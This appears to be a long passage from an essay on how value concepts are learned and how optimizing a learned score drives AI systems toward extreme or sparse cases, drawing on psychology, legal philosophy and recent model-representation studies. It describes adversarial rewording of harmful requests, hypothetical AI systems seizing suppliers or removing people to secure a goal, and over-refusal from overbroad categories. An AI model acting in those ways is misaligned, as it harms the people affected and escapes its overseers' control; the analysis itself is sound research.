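### When clear cases become rare

The boundary of a value word can also move while someone is using it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to decide, as if on a review board, whether to approve research proposals. Each person judged 240 invented proposals, which other raters had rated from very ethical to very unethical. According to Scientific American, researchers in one of the unethical proposals would ask volunteers to lick a frozen piece of human feces.

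Some participants saw fewer unethical proposals after the first 96. By the end, they rejected ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start. Participants who saw the same mix throughout did not change. The same pattern appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue, and when blue dots became more common, the effect reversed.

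The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid people to keep their standard constant. They tried these remedies only with dots, so a warning might work better for ethical judgements, where people can discuss their reasons. Some participants may also have felt they ought to keep rejecting a certain share of the proposals. In that case, the way they used their answers would have changed but the concept behind them would not, and the recorded judgements would look the same either way.

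Levari and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why words such as "abuse", "bullying" and "trauma" have broadened in recent decades. In 1960, Webster's dictionary defined aggression as an unprovoked attack or invasion, while today the word can include asking people where they are from. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether such changes are good.

Something similar could happen to people who label a model's answers as harmful or harmless. As the model improves, the worst answers become rare, and the labelers may start to mark milder ones as harmful. Two reward models trained a year apart, on labels made under the same written instructions, could then disagree most about the ambiguous answers. This is a prediction, since nobody in these experiments labeled AI outputs.

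### Vehicles in the park

Laws and codes of conduct try to fix a boundary in advance rather than case by case, but their wording can still leave some cases in doubt. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

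The purpose of a rule against vehicles in the park settles some of the doubtful cases. If the town council wanted to keep the park quiet and safe, people can work out that a baby carriage is fine, although it has wheels and carries a passenger, and that a noisy motor scooter is not. Purpose can matter even in clear cases. In his 1958 reply to Hart, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked about a working army truck that some residents want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a typical vehicle, but it would not disturb anyone.

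Other cases stay open because the rule's purpose is incomplete. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considered an electrically powered toy car. The council wanted peace in the park, but it never considered how much peace to give up for the children who enjoy such toys. Until someone weighs the two, the rule's purpose doesn't settle whether the toy car counts as a vehicle. A survey about whether a toy car is a vehicle wouldn't help much, since the open question is what the park is for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has argued more generally that people draw the boundaries of some categories according to what they value.

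This is different from ignorance about bookends or euglenas, because a learner could know everything about toy cars and everything the council had in mind and still have to make a choice. But a learner who knows the purpose can settle many cases that nobody has labeled.

### Learned prototypes or reasons

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued, from the late 1980s on, that moral knowledge consists largely of learned prototypes. On his view, a child learns what is cruel or unfair from many examples, much as a neural network learns to recognize faces, and acquires a skill that goes far beyond any rule the child could state. Moral disagreements are then often about which prototype fits. For example, people may disagree about early abortion because one side sees the fetus as more like a small person and the other sees it as more like an unwelcome growth.

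Since Plato, many philosophers have tried to define notions such as justice by proposing conditions and testing them against cases. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1993 that if people store moral concepts as prototypes or exemplars, these philosophers may be looking for conditions that don't exist in anyone's mind.

The best argument for this view is that people cannot apply a rule without recognizing the cases it covers. Someone who accepts "do not lie" still has to recognize a lie, and Coleman and Kay's readers could do this without agreeing on a definition. A further rule defining a lie would contain words such as "deceive", which also need interpretation. At some point a person has to recognize a case without consulting another rule, and learned examples are a plausible source of that ability.

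The best argument against treating value words as graded categories is that people use reasons to correct what they learned from examples. Someone who grew up among slaveholders could learn to agree with the neighbors about which treatment of slaves was fair, and more examples of the same kind would only strengthen that agreement. To see that slavery itself was wrong, that person needed a reason that applied to everyone, such as that slaves, too, suffer and have plans of their own.

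A defender of prototypes can answer that the critic of slavery offers a different prototype, perhaps kidnapping, and gets people to see the resemblance. Much moral persuasion does work this way. But slavery also resembles ordinary farm labor in some ways, and someone has to explain why the resemblance to kidnapping is the one that counts. Fuller's truck raises the same difficulty, because it is almost exactly like other vehicles and people still have a good reason to let it into the park.

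In 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to combine the two views. He accepted that much moral skill comes from learned examples, but argued that stated rules and reasons help people with different experience show each other what matters and solve problems together. His position seems the most plausible. The experiments on lying fit the idea that people sort cases by several weighted features, but they record only people's verdicts, so they can't show that people have no other basis for judging.

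The second premise is therefore right about an important part of how people acquire value concepts, although the direct evidence is mostly about lying and research ethics, with little on harm or happiness. The premise leaves out the reasons people use to revise their verdicts and extend them to new cases. A model that learns only from the verdicts might reproduce people's judgements on familiar cases without learning those reasons.

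## Graded structure in machine-learned categories

The second premise also applies to models. A language model learns its categories by predicting the next word of ordinary text, or from judgements that developers add later, rather than from a list of birds or a definition of harm. Researchers look for graded structure either by questioning the model and studying its answers, as psychologists do with people, or by treating its internal states as points in a feature space and measuring the distances between them. The results depend heavily on which method they use and, for the second, on which internal states they measure.

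Early results were mixed, and *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Heyman and Heyman found in 2019 that word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed point, predicted typicality ratings poorly. In 2024 they found that ChatGPT could produce ratings that matched people's about as closely as another person's would. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) found that language models came closer than image models to people's typicality ratings. Engineers have also built image classifiers that average a few labeled pictures of each class and assign a new picture to the nearest average. These work well, but they are not evidence that models form prototypes unprompted, since the engineers built the prototypes in.

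### Clear categories, weak typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized the classic ratings from Rosch (1973, 1975) and McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), 1,049 items in all, and compared them with more than 40 models. The largest model had 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the comparison required access to the models' internal numbers.

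They represented each word in two ways. One was the fixed vector that the model looks up before any processing. The other was the word's vector in each later layer when the model processed a sentence such as "This is a robin." The k-means algorithm then grouped the vectors into as many clusters as there are human categories, using no labels, only how close each vector was to its cluster's average.

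The clusters agreed fairly well with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, average agreement was about 0.45 for the fixed vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Bigger models did no better, and BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60. In OLMo-7B, agreement rose from near 0 to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, so broad categories form early.

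The exact level of agreement is less certain than these figures suggest. Picking each model's best layer after seeing the scores inflates the 0.55 slightly. In a table in the paper's appendix, the fixed vectors' scores are also all below 0.3, and the paper does not explain why they are lower than the 0.45.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector is to the vector for its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird", and correlated these similarities with people's typicality ratings. The table gives the correlations for the fixed vectors of five models.

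| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The two large chatbot-style models do worst, behind even Word2Vec, a far simpler model from 2013, and CLIP, which learned to match captions with pictures. Shani and colleagues suggest that training a model to represent text gives it better category structure than training it to write text. Using later layers did not help much, which counts against another possible explanation, that a large model does most of its processing in those layers and its fixed vectors are a poor place to look. At the layers that separated the categories best, typicality correlations were generally even weaker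 than in the fixed vectors, and BERT's fell from 0.38 to −0.12 on the 1973 ratings.

It is also unclear what the numbers measure. The paper's text describes them as the similarity between an item and its category's name, but the captions of the results describe them as the similarity between an item and the center of its cluster. A prototype model compares items with the center, and the vector for the word "bird" need not be close to the average of the vectors for individual birds.

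Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that models compress their categories harder than people do and lose meaning in the process. They score a way of sorting items $X$ into clusters $C$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that an item's cluster gives about which item it is, $D$ is the average squared distance from an item to its cluster's average, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. A lower score means a more efficient sorting, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But k-means works by making $D$ small. The clusters it finds in a model's space therefore have a built-in advantage there over categories that people formed for their own purposes. The weak typicality correlations are better evidence of a difference between models and people than this score is.

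### Nearest prototypes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, got much closer to human categories by extracting the model's representations differently. They gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 24 worked examples, each consisting of a description, an arrow and the right word, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and an arrow. The model completed about 89% of new descriptions with exactly the right word. The researchers took its internal state at the final arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as its representation of the concept.

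They then sorted 962 everyday concepts into 23 categories with a simple prototype rule. For each concept, they averaged the representations of the other members of every category and assigned the concept to the category with the nearest average. This was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% when the same rule was used with word vectors. An exemplar rule, based on the nearest single concept instead of the nearest average, did about as well as the prototype rule, so the result does not favour either theory of what a learner stores.

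The same space can produce both these figures and the weak results of Shani and colleagues, though the two seem to contradict each other. For example, a toy space might have two dimensions. One is how common an animal's name is, from 0 for rare to 10 for common, and the other is 0 for birds and 1 for fish. Half of the birds and half of the fish have common names.

| Animals | Position | Distance to average bird (5, 0) | Distance to average fish (5, 1) |
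|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with rare names | (0, 0) | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Birds with common names | (10, 0) | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Fish with rare names | (0, 1) | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Fish with common names | (10, 1) | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Here, k-means with two clusters separates the rare names from the common ones, because that gap is ten times wider than the gap between the categories. Its clusters match the human categories no better than chance. The nearest-prototype rule still classifies every animal correctly, even though all birds are equally far from the average bird and the distances therefore contain no information about typicality. Correct classification requires only that an animal be slightly closer to its own category's prototype than to any other, while typicality depends on the order of the distances within a category.

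Xu and colleagues set an easier test, because their rule had the correct labels for all the other concepts, while k-means had to discover the categories by itself. They also gave the model a description of each concept, which removes the ambiguity of a bare word like "bat" (an animal or a piece of sports equipment). They left out concepts that belong to more than one category. This makes the test cleaner but removes many of the boundary cases, so the 91% is mostly a result about clear cases.

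Their model did contain a lot of graded information. To place animals on a scale of size, for instance, they drew a line through the model's space from the ant to the whale and looked at where other animals fell along it. They did this for 52 combinations of a category and a property, and the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. The weakest result was for the age of clothing. Properties such as size and danger are different from typicality, but Rosch and Mervis traced typicality to shared attributes, so a model with good information about attributes has at least the information from which typicality could be derived.

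People's similarity judgements were harder to match. The odd one out of three concepts, based on the model's distances, matched a person's choice 52% of the time. Guessing would match 33% of the time, and people agree with each other about 68% of the time, which sets the ceiling. The model did worst where people judged by color or texture, as one would expect from training on text alone.

A good score from such a reading shows that the information is in the model, but the model may not use it. Xu and colleagues say that language models do not necessarily draw on these representations when they write ordinary text. The availability of the information still matters a good deal for a learned value, because the final layer of a reward model can learn to use whatever the earlier layers provide, even if the fixed vectors for "honest" and "answer" are not close together.

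### Kinds of dog and kinds of fir

Pedrotti and colleagues studied narrower categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, drinking glasses and fir trees, and gave eight models the same task. They ranked each kind by its availability, which is higher when more people name it and when it comes earlier in their lists.

The five most available kinds from a model overlapped with people's top five by 24% at best. For "dog", people's top five were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. The model with the best overall score shared three of these and replaced the other two with the beagle and the Siberian husky, which is still a reasonable list. Two groups of Italians would not produce identical lists either, so 100% overlap is the wrong standard.

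The models sometimes made up examples. Llama 3.1, the most reliable of the eight, produced phrases that appear in a large collection of Italian text 82% of the time. Many of the rest followed the pattern of a real name. After the red fir and the Douglas fir, it listed a "red California fir", which does not exist, and after a five-armed candelabrum, it listed one with thirteen arms. It had learned the form of fir names better than which firs exist. It also gave real examples that people did not come up with, and listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while the Italian speakers listed five.

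The researchers gave each model up to ten kinds that people had listed and had it pick their category, by comparing how probable the model made a sentence with each possible category name in it. The models found the right one of 187 narrow categories 84% to 98% of the time, but the right one of 12 broad categories, such as plants or vehicles, only 38% to 64% of the time. The narrow test was easier partly because many kinds contain the name of their category, as "Christmas fir" does. Still, a model can link a Christmas fir to firs quite reliably and often fail to link it to plants.

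Pedrotti and colleagues also tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to the most available kind than to the least available one. Llama 3.1 got 73% of these pairs right for categories where people had produced few kinds and 61% for those with many, while several other models were near the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 did better where the two kinds differed more in availability. So model probabilities follow the availability ordering to some extent, but weakly. Hampton's work on birds also showed that availability is not quite the same as typicality.

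### Is an olive a vehicle?

If the only categories were vehicles and weapons, a nearest-prototype rule would classify an olive as one or the other, although people can say that it is neither. The earlier formulas similarly classified a 1,000 kg animal as a dog.

In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) asked people and AI systems whether each item from Rosch and Mervis's study belongs to its own category and whether it belongs to the others. A model could answer "Is a car a vehicle?" by recalling something from its training text. Few people have ever written down that an olive is not a vehicle, so asking about the olive is a better test of the concept.

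The models made some surprising mistakes. They accepted "words", which Rosch and Mervis list as a very untypical weapon, as a member of categories such as vehicles and clothing. They also classified several vegetables as fruit and things from other categories as weapons. Calling a vegetable a fruit may sometimes be defensible, since botanists classify cucumbers as fruit.

Asking whether an olive is a vehicle tests a sparse region rather than a boundary case like bookends. People answer easily because they know what vehicles are for. If models fail on such questions, a learned concept can go wrong far from the clear examples, even where the human concept is definite.

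A general tendency to answer "yes" could produce some of these mistakes without any fault in the concept, though the effect on users would be much the same. A system with a rule against helping people obtain weapons has to decide what counts as a weapon, and if it counts too many things as weapons, it will refuse harmless requests. Rane and colleagues report that the errors they found lead to problematic behavior in later tasks, with consequences for safety.

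### Moral categories in 23 models

The structure of a model's moral categories should matter because a learner extends each lesson to the cases it treats as similar. A model that learns it is wrong to read a colleague's diary will correctly extend the lesson to the colleague's private messages if those are closest to the diary in its feature space. If the colleague's published novel is closest instead, the model will condemn reading it, which is harmless, and may miss the messages. Researchers have tested this with simple agents that pick actions from a list and receive people's moral ratings as rewards. Agents generalized better when the similarities they relied on were closer to people's.

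Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, looked for human-like moral categories in 23 language models. A model with such categories would keep opposed ones apart and preserve the order from typical to less typical cases within each. The models often did neither, including larger models and those at later stages of alignment training, in which developers adjust a model's behavior to fit what people want.

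A chatbot can give fluent, correct answers to moral questions even if its internal states are not grouped by right and wrong. "A nurse comforts a frightened patient" and "a nurse slaps a frightened patient" have the same setting, the same people and nearly the same words. In a representation space organized mostly by topic, these two sentences are close together, and both are far from a sentence about a soldier comforting a prisoner. The model can still distinguish comforting from slapping when someone asks it to judge the two cases.

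Li and colleagues think this weakness helps explain adversarial attacks, in which someone rewrites a harmful request so that a model no longer treats it as harmful. A person easily sees that a request for help with a burglary is the same request when written as a poem, but a model whose categories follow the wording more than the harm might miss this.

### Changing the structure to test its effect

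Comparing existing models cannot settle whether the structure causes the failures. In computer vision, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) point out in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* that some models with more human-like representations have withstood adversarial attacks better. But those models also differ from others in size and training, and any of these differences could be the cause. To find out, researchers have to change the representation and see what happens.

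Li and colleagues did this with 251,334 human moral annotations, which they used in two ways. In the standard way, the model judges a case, and training raises the probability of the judgement that people gave. This trains the model's answers but does not specify how the model should arrange the cases internally.

They call their own method representational similarity optimization. It trains the arrangement and leaves the answers alone. The simplest objective of this general kind would be to make

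$$\sum_{i,j} (s_{ij} - h_{ij})^2$$

as small as possible, where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the model's internal states for cases $i$ and $j$, and $h_{ij}$ is the similarity that people's moral judgements imply for the same two cases. Training of this sort would push the comforting nurse and the slapping nurse apart and pull the comforting nurse and the comforting soldier together. It never tells the model what to write.

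| | Training on answers | Training on similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements when asked | Learned the intended judgements | Smaller improvement |
| Structure of moral categories | Largely unchanged | Reorganized |
| Resistance to adversarial attacks | Fell | Rose |

The improvement in resistance held for models of different sizes, several benchmarks and several kinds of attack.

Both methods used the same annotations, so the difference in their results cannot come from the information in the data. Better explicit judgements cannot explain it either, because the models that improved more on those became easier to attack. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between finished models. It also suggests that a developer who checks only a model's answers to moral questions could see improvement while the model becomes less safe.

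The two methods still differ in more than the structure they produce. Training on answers may itself have done damage, since a model that spends thousands of steps giving brief moral verdicts might lose some of its earlier training in how to refuse harmful requests. That would explain the fall in the middle column of the table, though not the rise in the last one. The rise could have another cause, which is that any training that spreads out a model's internal states makes attacks harder, whether or not the new arrangement reflects morality. Training a model in the same way on similarities between, say, animals would test this. If that model resisted attacks equally well, the moral structure would not explain the rise.

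The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of graded typicality. People's judgements contain both a division between opposed categories and an order of typicality within each, and the new training moves the model towards both. Perhaps nearly all of the benefit comes from the division. In that case a model with no order of typicality within its categories would do just as well, and prototype theory would explain little of the result. One could test this by scrambling the order within each category before training while keeping the division intact.

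An attack of this kind is only one way for a concept to fail. The attacker disguises a request that people clearly recognize as harmful, so there is a right answer and the model misses it. Better structure might help much less where people disagree about the right answer, or where a search picks the highest-scoring option from thousands.

### Moral directions inside models

Two other papers from 2026 give a more orderly picture of morality inside language models. Both use Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on a few innate concerns. Each concern pairs something good with its opposite: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and, in later versions, liberty and oppression.

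Their basic tool is a direction in the model's feature space. If $h$ is the list of numbers that makes up an internal state, a direction $w$ assigns it the score

$$w \cdot h = \sum_k w_k h_k$$

A researcher can find such a direction by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell texts about care from other texts. The trained probe's weights are the direction. One precedent outside morality is the 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction controls whether a chatbot refuses a request.

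*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different moral foundations correspond to clearly separable directions in a model's internal states, and that the arrangement of these directions agrees with human moral perceptions. When the researchers added one of these directions to the internal states as the model ran, its answers shifted in the predicted way. This result addresses the worry that a probe can find information the model never uses.

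*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains a probe for each foundation and compares the angles between the resulting directions. A very small angle between the directions for loyalty and authority, for example, would mean that the model represents the two as almost the same thing, while a right angle would mean that it represents them separately.

Moral concepts can be clearly separable in one study and poorly separated in another partly because a probe can ignore dimensions that a distance measure includes. In the toy space of birds and fish, a probe can read only the dimension where the two groups never overlap, while any measure that uses the whole distance is dominated by the dimension for common names. Similarly, a model could have a good direction for care while its overall similarities follow the topic of the text.

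The studies may also test different distinctions. Telling care from loyalty depends partly on subject matter, since texts about nursing differ from texts about treason, whereas telling care from harm requires separating right from wrong within one subject. A model could group a nurse who comforts a patient with one who slaps a patient, since both cases concern care and harm, and place them far from a traitor. It would then distinguish moral foundations from one another well but do badly at telling opposites apart within a foundation. Li and colleagues report this second weakness.

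Together, the results make it likely that language models contain usable information about moral categories but do not arrange cases by it as people do. How much this matters depends on what a developer builds. A reward model trained on plenty of comparisons can learn to use the right direction for the cases in its training data. But the score of an unusual case may depend on dimensions that made no difference in training, and human-like similarities would be more useful for such cases.

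Unlike similarity to a prototype, the score along a direction $w$ has no peak. It keeps rising as an internal state moves further along $w$, even past every case in the training data. A model that scores harm this way can therefore rank familiar cases from mild to severe, as people do, and still give its highest scores to states that resemble no harmful act anyone has described.

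## What optimization does to a learned concept

A harm score with no peak does little damage while a system only uses it to sort familiar requests. Problems start when a system searches for the options that score best. According to the fourth premise, such a search selects options from places where the concept is poorly defined, and does so more as optimization pressure rises. People often describe this as the search ending up at the "edge" of the concept, a word that can mean three different things.

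### Boundaries, gaps and extremes

It can mean a boundary case, where competent judges disagree; a sparse region, where the learner saw few or no examples; or an extreme solution, which pushes some property to its limit.

Boundary cases are not always rare or extreme. The living room with the jigsaw is a common sight, even though it is a boundary case. The one with the glued cushions is rare but easy to judge. An extreme solution can also be a clear case, just as the fastest sprint ever run is clearly fast.

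Which kind of edge a search reaches depends on the form of the learned score and on what else the designers ask for.

### One set of examples, four results

Suppose a household robot measures living rooms on two properties, how clear the floor is ($x$) and how straight everything stands ($y$). The average untidy room is at (0, 0) and the average tidy room is at (2, 2). Rooms of each kind scatter around their average in a bell curve with a variance of 1 on each property, so rooms at distance $d$ from the average are $e^{-d^2/2}$ times as common as rooms at the average. The training photographs show equal numbers of tidy and untidy rooms.

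The designers could turn these photographs into a score in at least two ways. They could score a room by its closeness to the tidy prototype, which gives a single peak at (2, 2). Or they could train a classifier to tell tidy rooms from untidy ones. An ideal classifier compares how common the two kinds are at each point, and its score is the logarithm of the odds that a room is tidy:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{tidy})}{P(\text{untidy})} = \frac{x^2+y^2}{2} - \frac{(x-2)^2+(y-2)^2}{2} = 2x+2y-4$$

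The log-odds are 4 at (2, 2), which is a probability of 98%, and they keep rising as $x$ and $y$ grow. The table shows where four instructions lead.

| Instruction to the robot | Result | Log-odds | Tidy rooms there, compared with (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to the prototype | (2, 2) | 4 | Equally common |
| Get the highest log-odds, with $x$ and $y$ at most 6 | (6, 6) | 20 | About nine million times rarer |
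| Reach log-odds of 0 with the least work | (1, 1) | 0 | 37% as common |
| Make $y$ as large as possible within distance 2 of the prototype | (2, 4) | 8 | 14% as common |

Maximizing the log-odds takes the robot into a sparse region. If a room at (6, 6) belongs to one of the two kinds, it is almost certainly tidy, as the classifier predicts, but it may belong to neither. Suppose one room in a thousand is of a third kind, perhaps rooms that someone has stripped bare, and that these rooms are spread evenly over a square 20 units wide. At (2, 2), tidy rooms outnumber them by about 32,000 to 1. At (6, 6), they outnumber tidy rooms by about 280 to 1, but the classifier still assigns "tidy" a probability close to 1.

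If the robot only has to pass the classifier and otherwise saves effort, it produces a boundary case. Here the work needed is the squared distance from the average untidy room, so the passing room that takes the least work is at (1, 1). The training rooms at that point are evenly split between tidy and untidy. Rooms like this are common, so more photographs would not help much.

At (2, 4), the robot has made everything as straight as it can without moving too far from the prototype. This solution is extreme but probably harmless. The classifier gives it a higher confidence score than the prototype, and about one tidy room in seven is at least as far from the average.

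More optimization pressure can also make the chosen room less typical under one score and more typical under the other. Suppose the robot picks from a random sample of tidy rooms instead of arranging a room itself. If it picks by log-odds, the highest-scoring of 10 rooms lies on average at about (3.1, 3.1) and the highest-scoring of 10,000 at about (4.7, 4.7), which is farther from the prototype at (2, 2). If it picks by closeness to the prototype, a larger sample brings the chosen room nearer to (2, 2).

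Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between better and worse answers, which makes them more like the classifier than the closeness score. A real reward model is not a straight line in two dimensions, so its score could level off or fall beyond the training examples, but nothing in the comparisons makes this happen.

### Peak shift in animals

Animals show a mild version of the same effect. An animal that has learned to respond to one rewarded stimulus, such as a light of a certain color, also responds to similar ones. According to *Odour generalisation and detection dog training*, its responses typically form a symmetrical curve with the peak at the rewarded stimulus. If the trainer then adds a stimulus that brings no reward, the peak moves away from it, to a stimulus the animal never met in training. Psychologists call this peak shift.

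*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* gives one explanation for how pigeons respond after training on colored lights, which adds a positive bell curve around the rewarded color to a negative one around the punished color. The negative curve lowers responses more on the punished color's side of the rewarded color than on the far side, so the peak of the sum shifts away from the punished color.

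The same calculation for the tidy rooms subtracts a bell curve at (0, 0) from an equally tall one at (2, 2). The peak moves only to about (2.03, 2.03), and beyond it the score falls back towards zero. The animal's curve therefore favors items slightly beyond the good examples but, unlike the log-odds, does not favor items far from everything the animal has seen.

Measured shifts can also be small. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees were shown an untrained stimulus that lay beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. They visited it about as often as the rewarded one. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that peak shift appears in people when something hinders them from using a rule. That fits the view that people can use reasons to correct what they would conclude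 from examples alone.

### Smiling faces

The best-known argument that search leads to extremes is Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* (2016). The title names the problem that the highest-scoring solution tends to be a weird extreme, even when the designers intended an ordinary one.

Yudkowsky's main example is an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile. A system would learn to recognize smiles from pictures, and the smiles were supposed to stand for happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the score counts smiling faces of any size, making them smaller raises the score because the same material makes more of them. Halving every dimension of a solid face, for example, leaves enough material for eight.

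The system picks the smallest smiles because it is maximizing their number, not because the word "smile" is vague. If it picked at random from everything that could count as a smile, it might pick something odd, but it would have no tendency to pick the smallest. A molecular smiley face is an extreme solution in a sparse region, but it is hardly a boundary case, since nobody would mistake it for a happy person.

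Yudkowsky adds that the problem could stay hidden for a long time. A weak system can get more smiles only in ordinary ways, such as pleasing people, so its behavior looks right. The molecular faces become the best option only once the system can make them. Good results from a weak system are therefore poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

The example is a thought experiment, and its outcome depends on how the recognizer scores small faces. A recognizer that scored closeness to typical photographs might give a molecular face a score of zero. Yudkowsky also assumes that human values are complex. If they were simple, designers could write them down in full, and the most extreme solution would be the best one.

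### Variables that the score leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell gave a more general reason to expect extremes. When an objective depends on only some of the world's variables, a system that optimizes it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those variables. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

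This happens because variables compete for resources. If a variable outside the objective uses time, space or money that could raise a variable in the objective, the system scores higher by taking those resources away, and it can keep doing so until none are left. The living room ends up empty in this way if the score measures clear floor but not whether anyone can sit down. A variable that competes with nothing in the objective isn't pushed to an extreme in this way, which is one reason Russell's claim needs the word "often".

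*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that optimizes a score covering only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. All of these attributes draw on limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is then as low as it can go.

The result can still be better than the starting point, as Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows with a small example. People value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, so the true value is $x + y$. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

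$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best possible state has happiness ($x$) and beauty ($y$) both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends at $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a total of 4.25. People who started with 3 of each are worse off, since their total fell from 6 to 4.25. People who started with 2 of each are slightly better off, since their total rose from 4 to 4.25, although they lost all the beauty.

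Neth therefore looks for a condition that guarantees harm. Optimizing the score leaves people worse off than before if the score omits an attribute that the world currently has some of, and no gain elsewhere could make up for reducing that attribute to its minimum. This condition seems likely to hold for things such as freedom or health, and less likely for the straightness of cushions.

### Scores that cover everything

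Adding the missing variables helps but does not remove the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study scores that increase with every attribute people care about but weight those attributes differently than people do. In their example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as its owners do. If it gives enough weight to meals, it serves as many as it can and sacrifices satisfaction completely. Including every attribute in the score does at least prevent pure waste, because optimization ends where no attribute could rise without another falling.

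A score can be accurate for almost every option and still be highest for a disastrous one. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which can be set in four ways.

| Setting | Value to people | Faulty score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

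The score is wrong about one setting in four, and a system that maximizes it chooses the crash. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so one fatal error becomes an ever smaller share of them. Cross and colleagues prove that, for a continuous world, such a score exists however small a share of cases the designers allow to be badly wrong. They construct it by adding a very thin spike to the true value function at the worst possible state.

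This proves only that such scores exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spike is not particularly natural and that they have not shown how likely training is to produce anything like it.

An error limit that holds for every option would rule the spike out. Suppose the score $s$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the true value $v$. Let $a$ be the option with the highest score and $b$ the option with the highest true value. Then

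$$v(a) \ge s(a) - \varepsilon \ge s(b) - \varepsilon \ge v(b) - 2\varepsilon$$

so choosing by the score costs at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard the system searches. Serious harm therefore requires a large error on some option within reach. Tests on typical cases measure the average error, which can be tiny while the largest error is huge.

### Peaked scores under uncertainty

A score with a peak at an ordinary value, such as closeness to a prototype, seems to avoid the drive to extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that it may not when the world is unpredictable. Suppose designers want a factory to make 15 widgets and give its AI system the score $-(v-15)^2$, where $v$ is the number it makes. Averaged over chance events, the score is

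$$-\mathrm{var}(v) - (E[v] - 15)^2$$

where $E[v]$ is the average output and $\mathrm{var}(v)$ measures how much output varies. Once the average is exactly 15, the system can still raise its score by reducing the variation. It might build spare capacity or take control of its suppliers, and in the worst case remove people who could interfere. A robot that scores rooms by closeness to the tidy prototype could similarly gain by locking the children out.

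Yudkowsky similarly argues that a system that gets the maximum score for filling a cauldron, and nothing extra for more water, could still take drastic steps to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. The gain is small and shrinks as the system approaches certainty, so even a modest penalty for drastic action could outweigh it. A system that maximizes the log-odds of success has no such limit on what it can gain.

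### Happiness and morality far from ordinary life

Clearly no one wanted molecular smiley faces, but for some value words, people may no longer agree about what they want once a search has gone far enough. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) starts with surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are.

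Alexander concludes that "happiness" refers to a bundle of features that usually occur together. A child hears that a rich man with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain is not. The child can't tell from these examples whether happiness means satisfaction with life or positive emotion, because the rich man has both and the prisoner has neither. Two children could learn different concepts from these examples and agree on nearly every case they discuss, but disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

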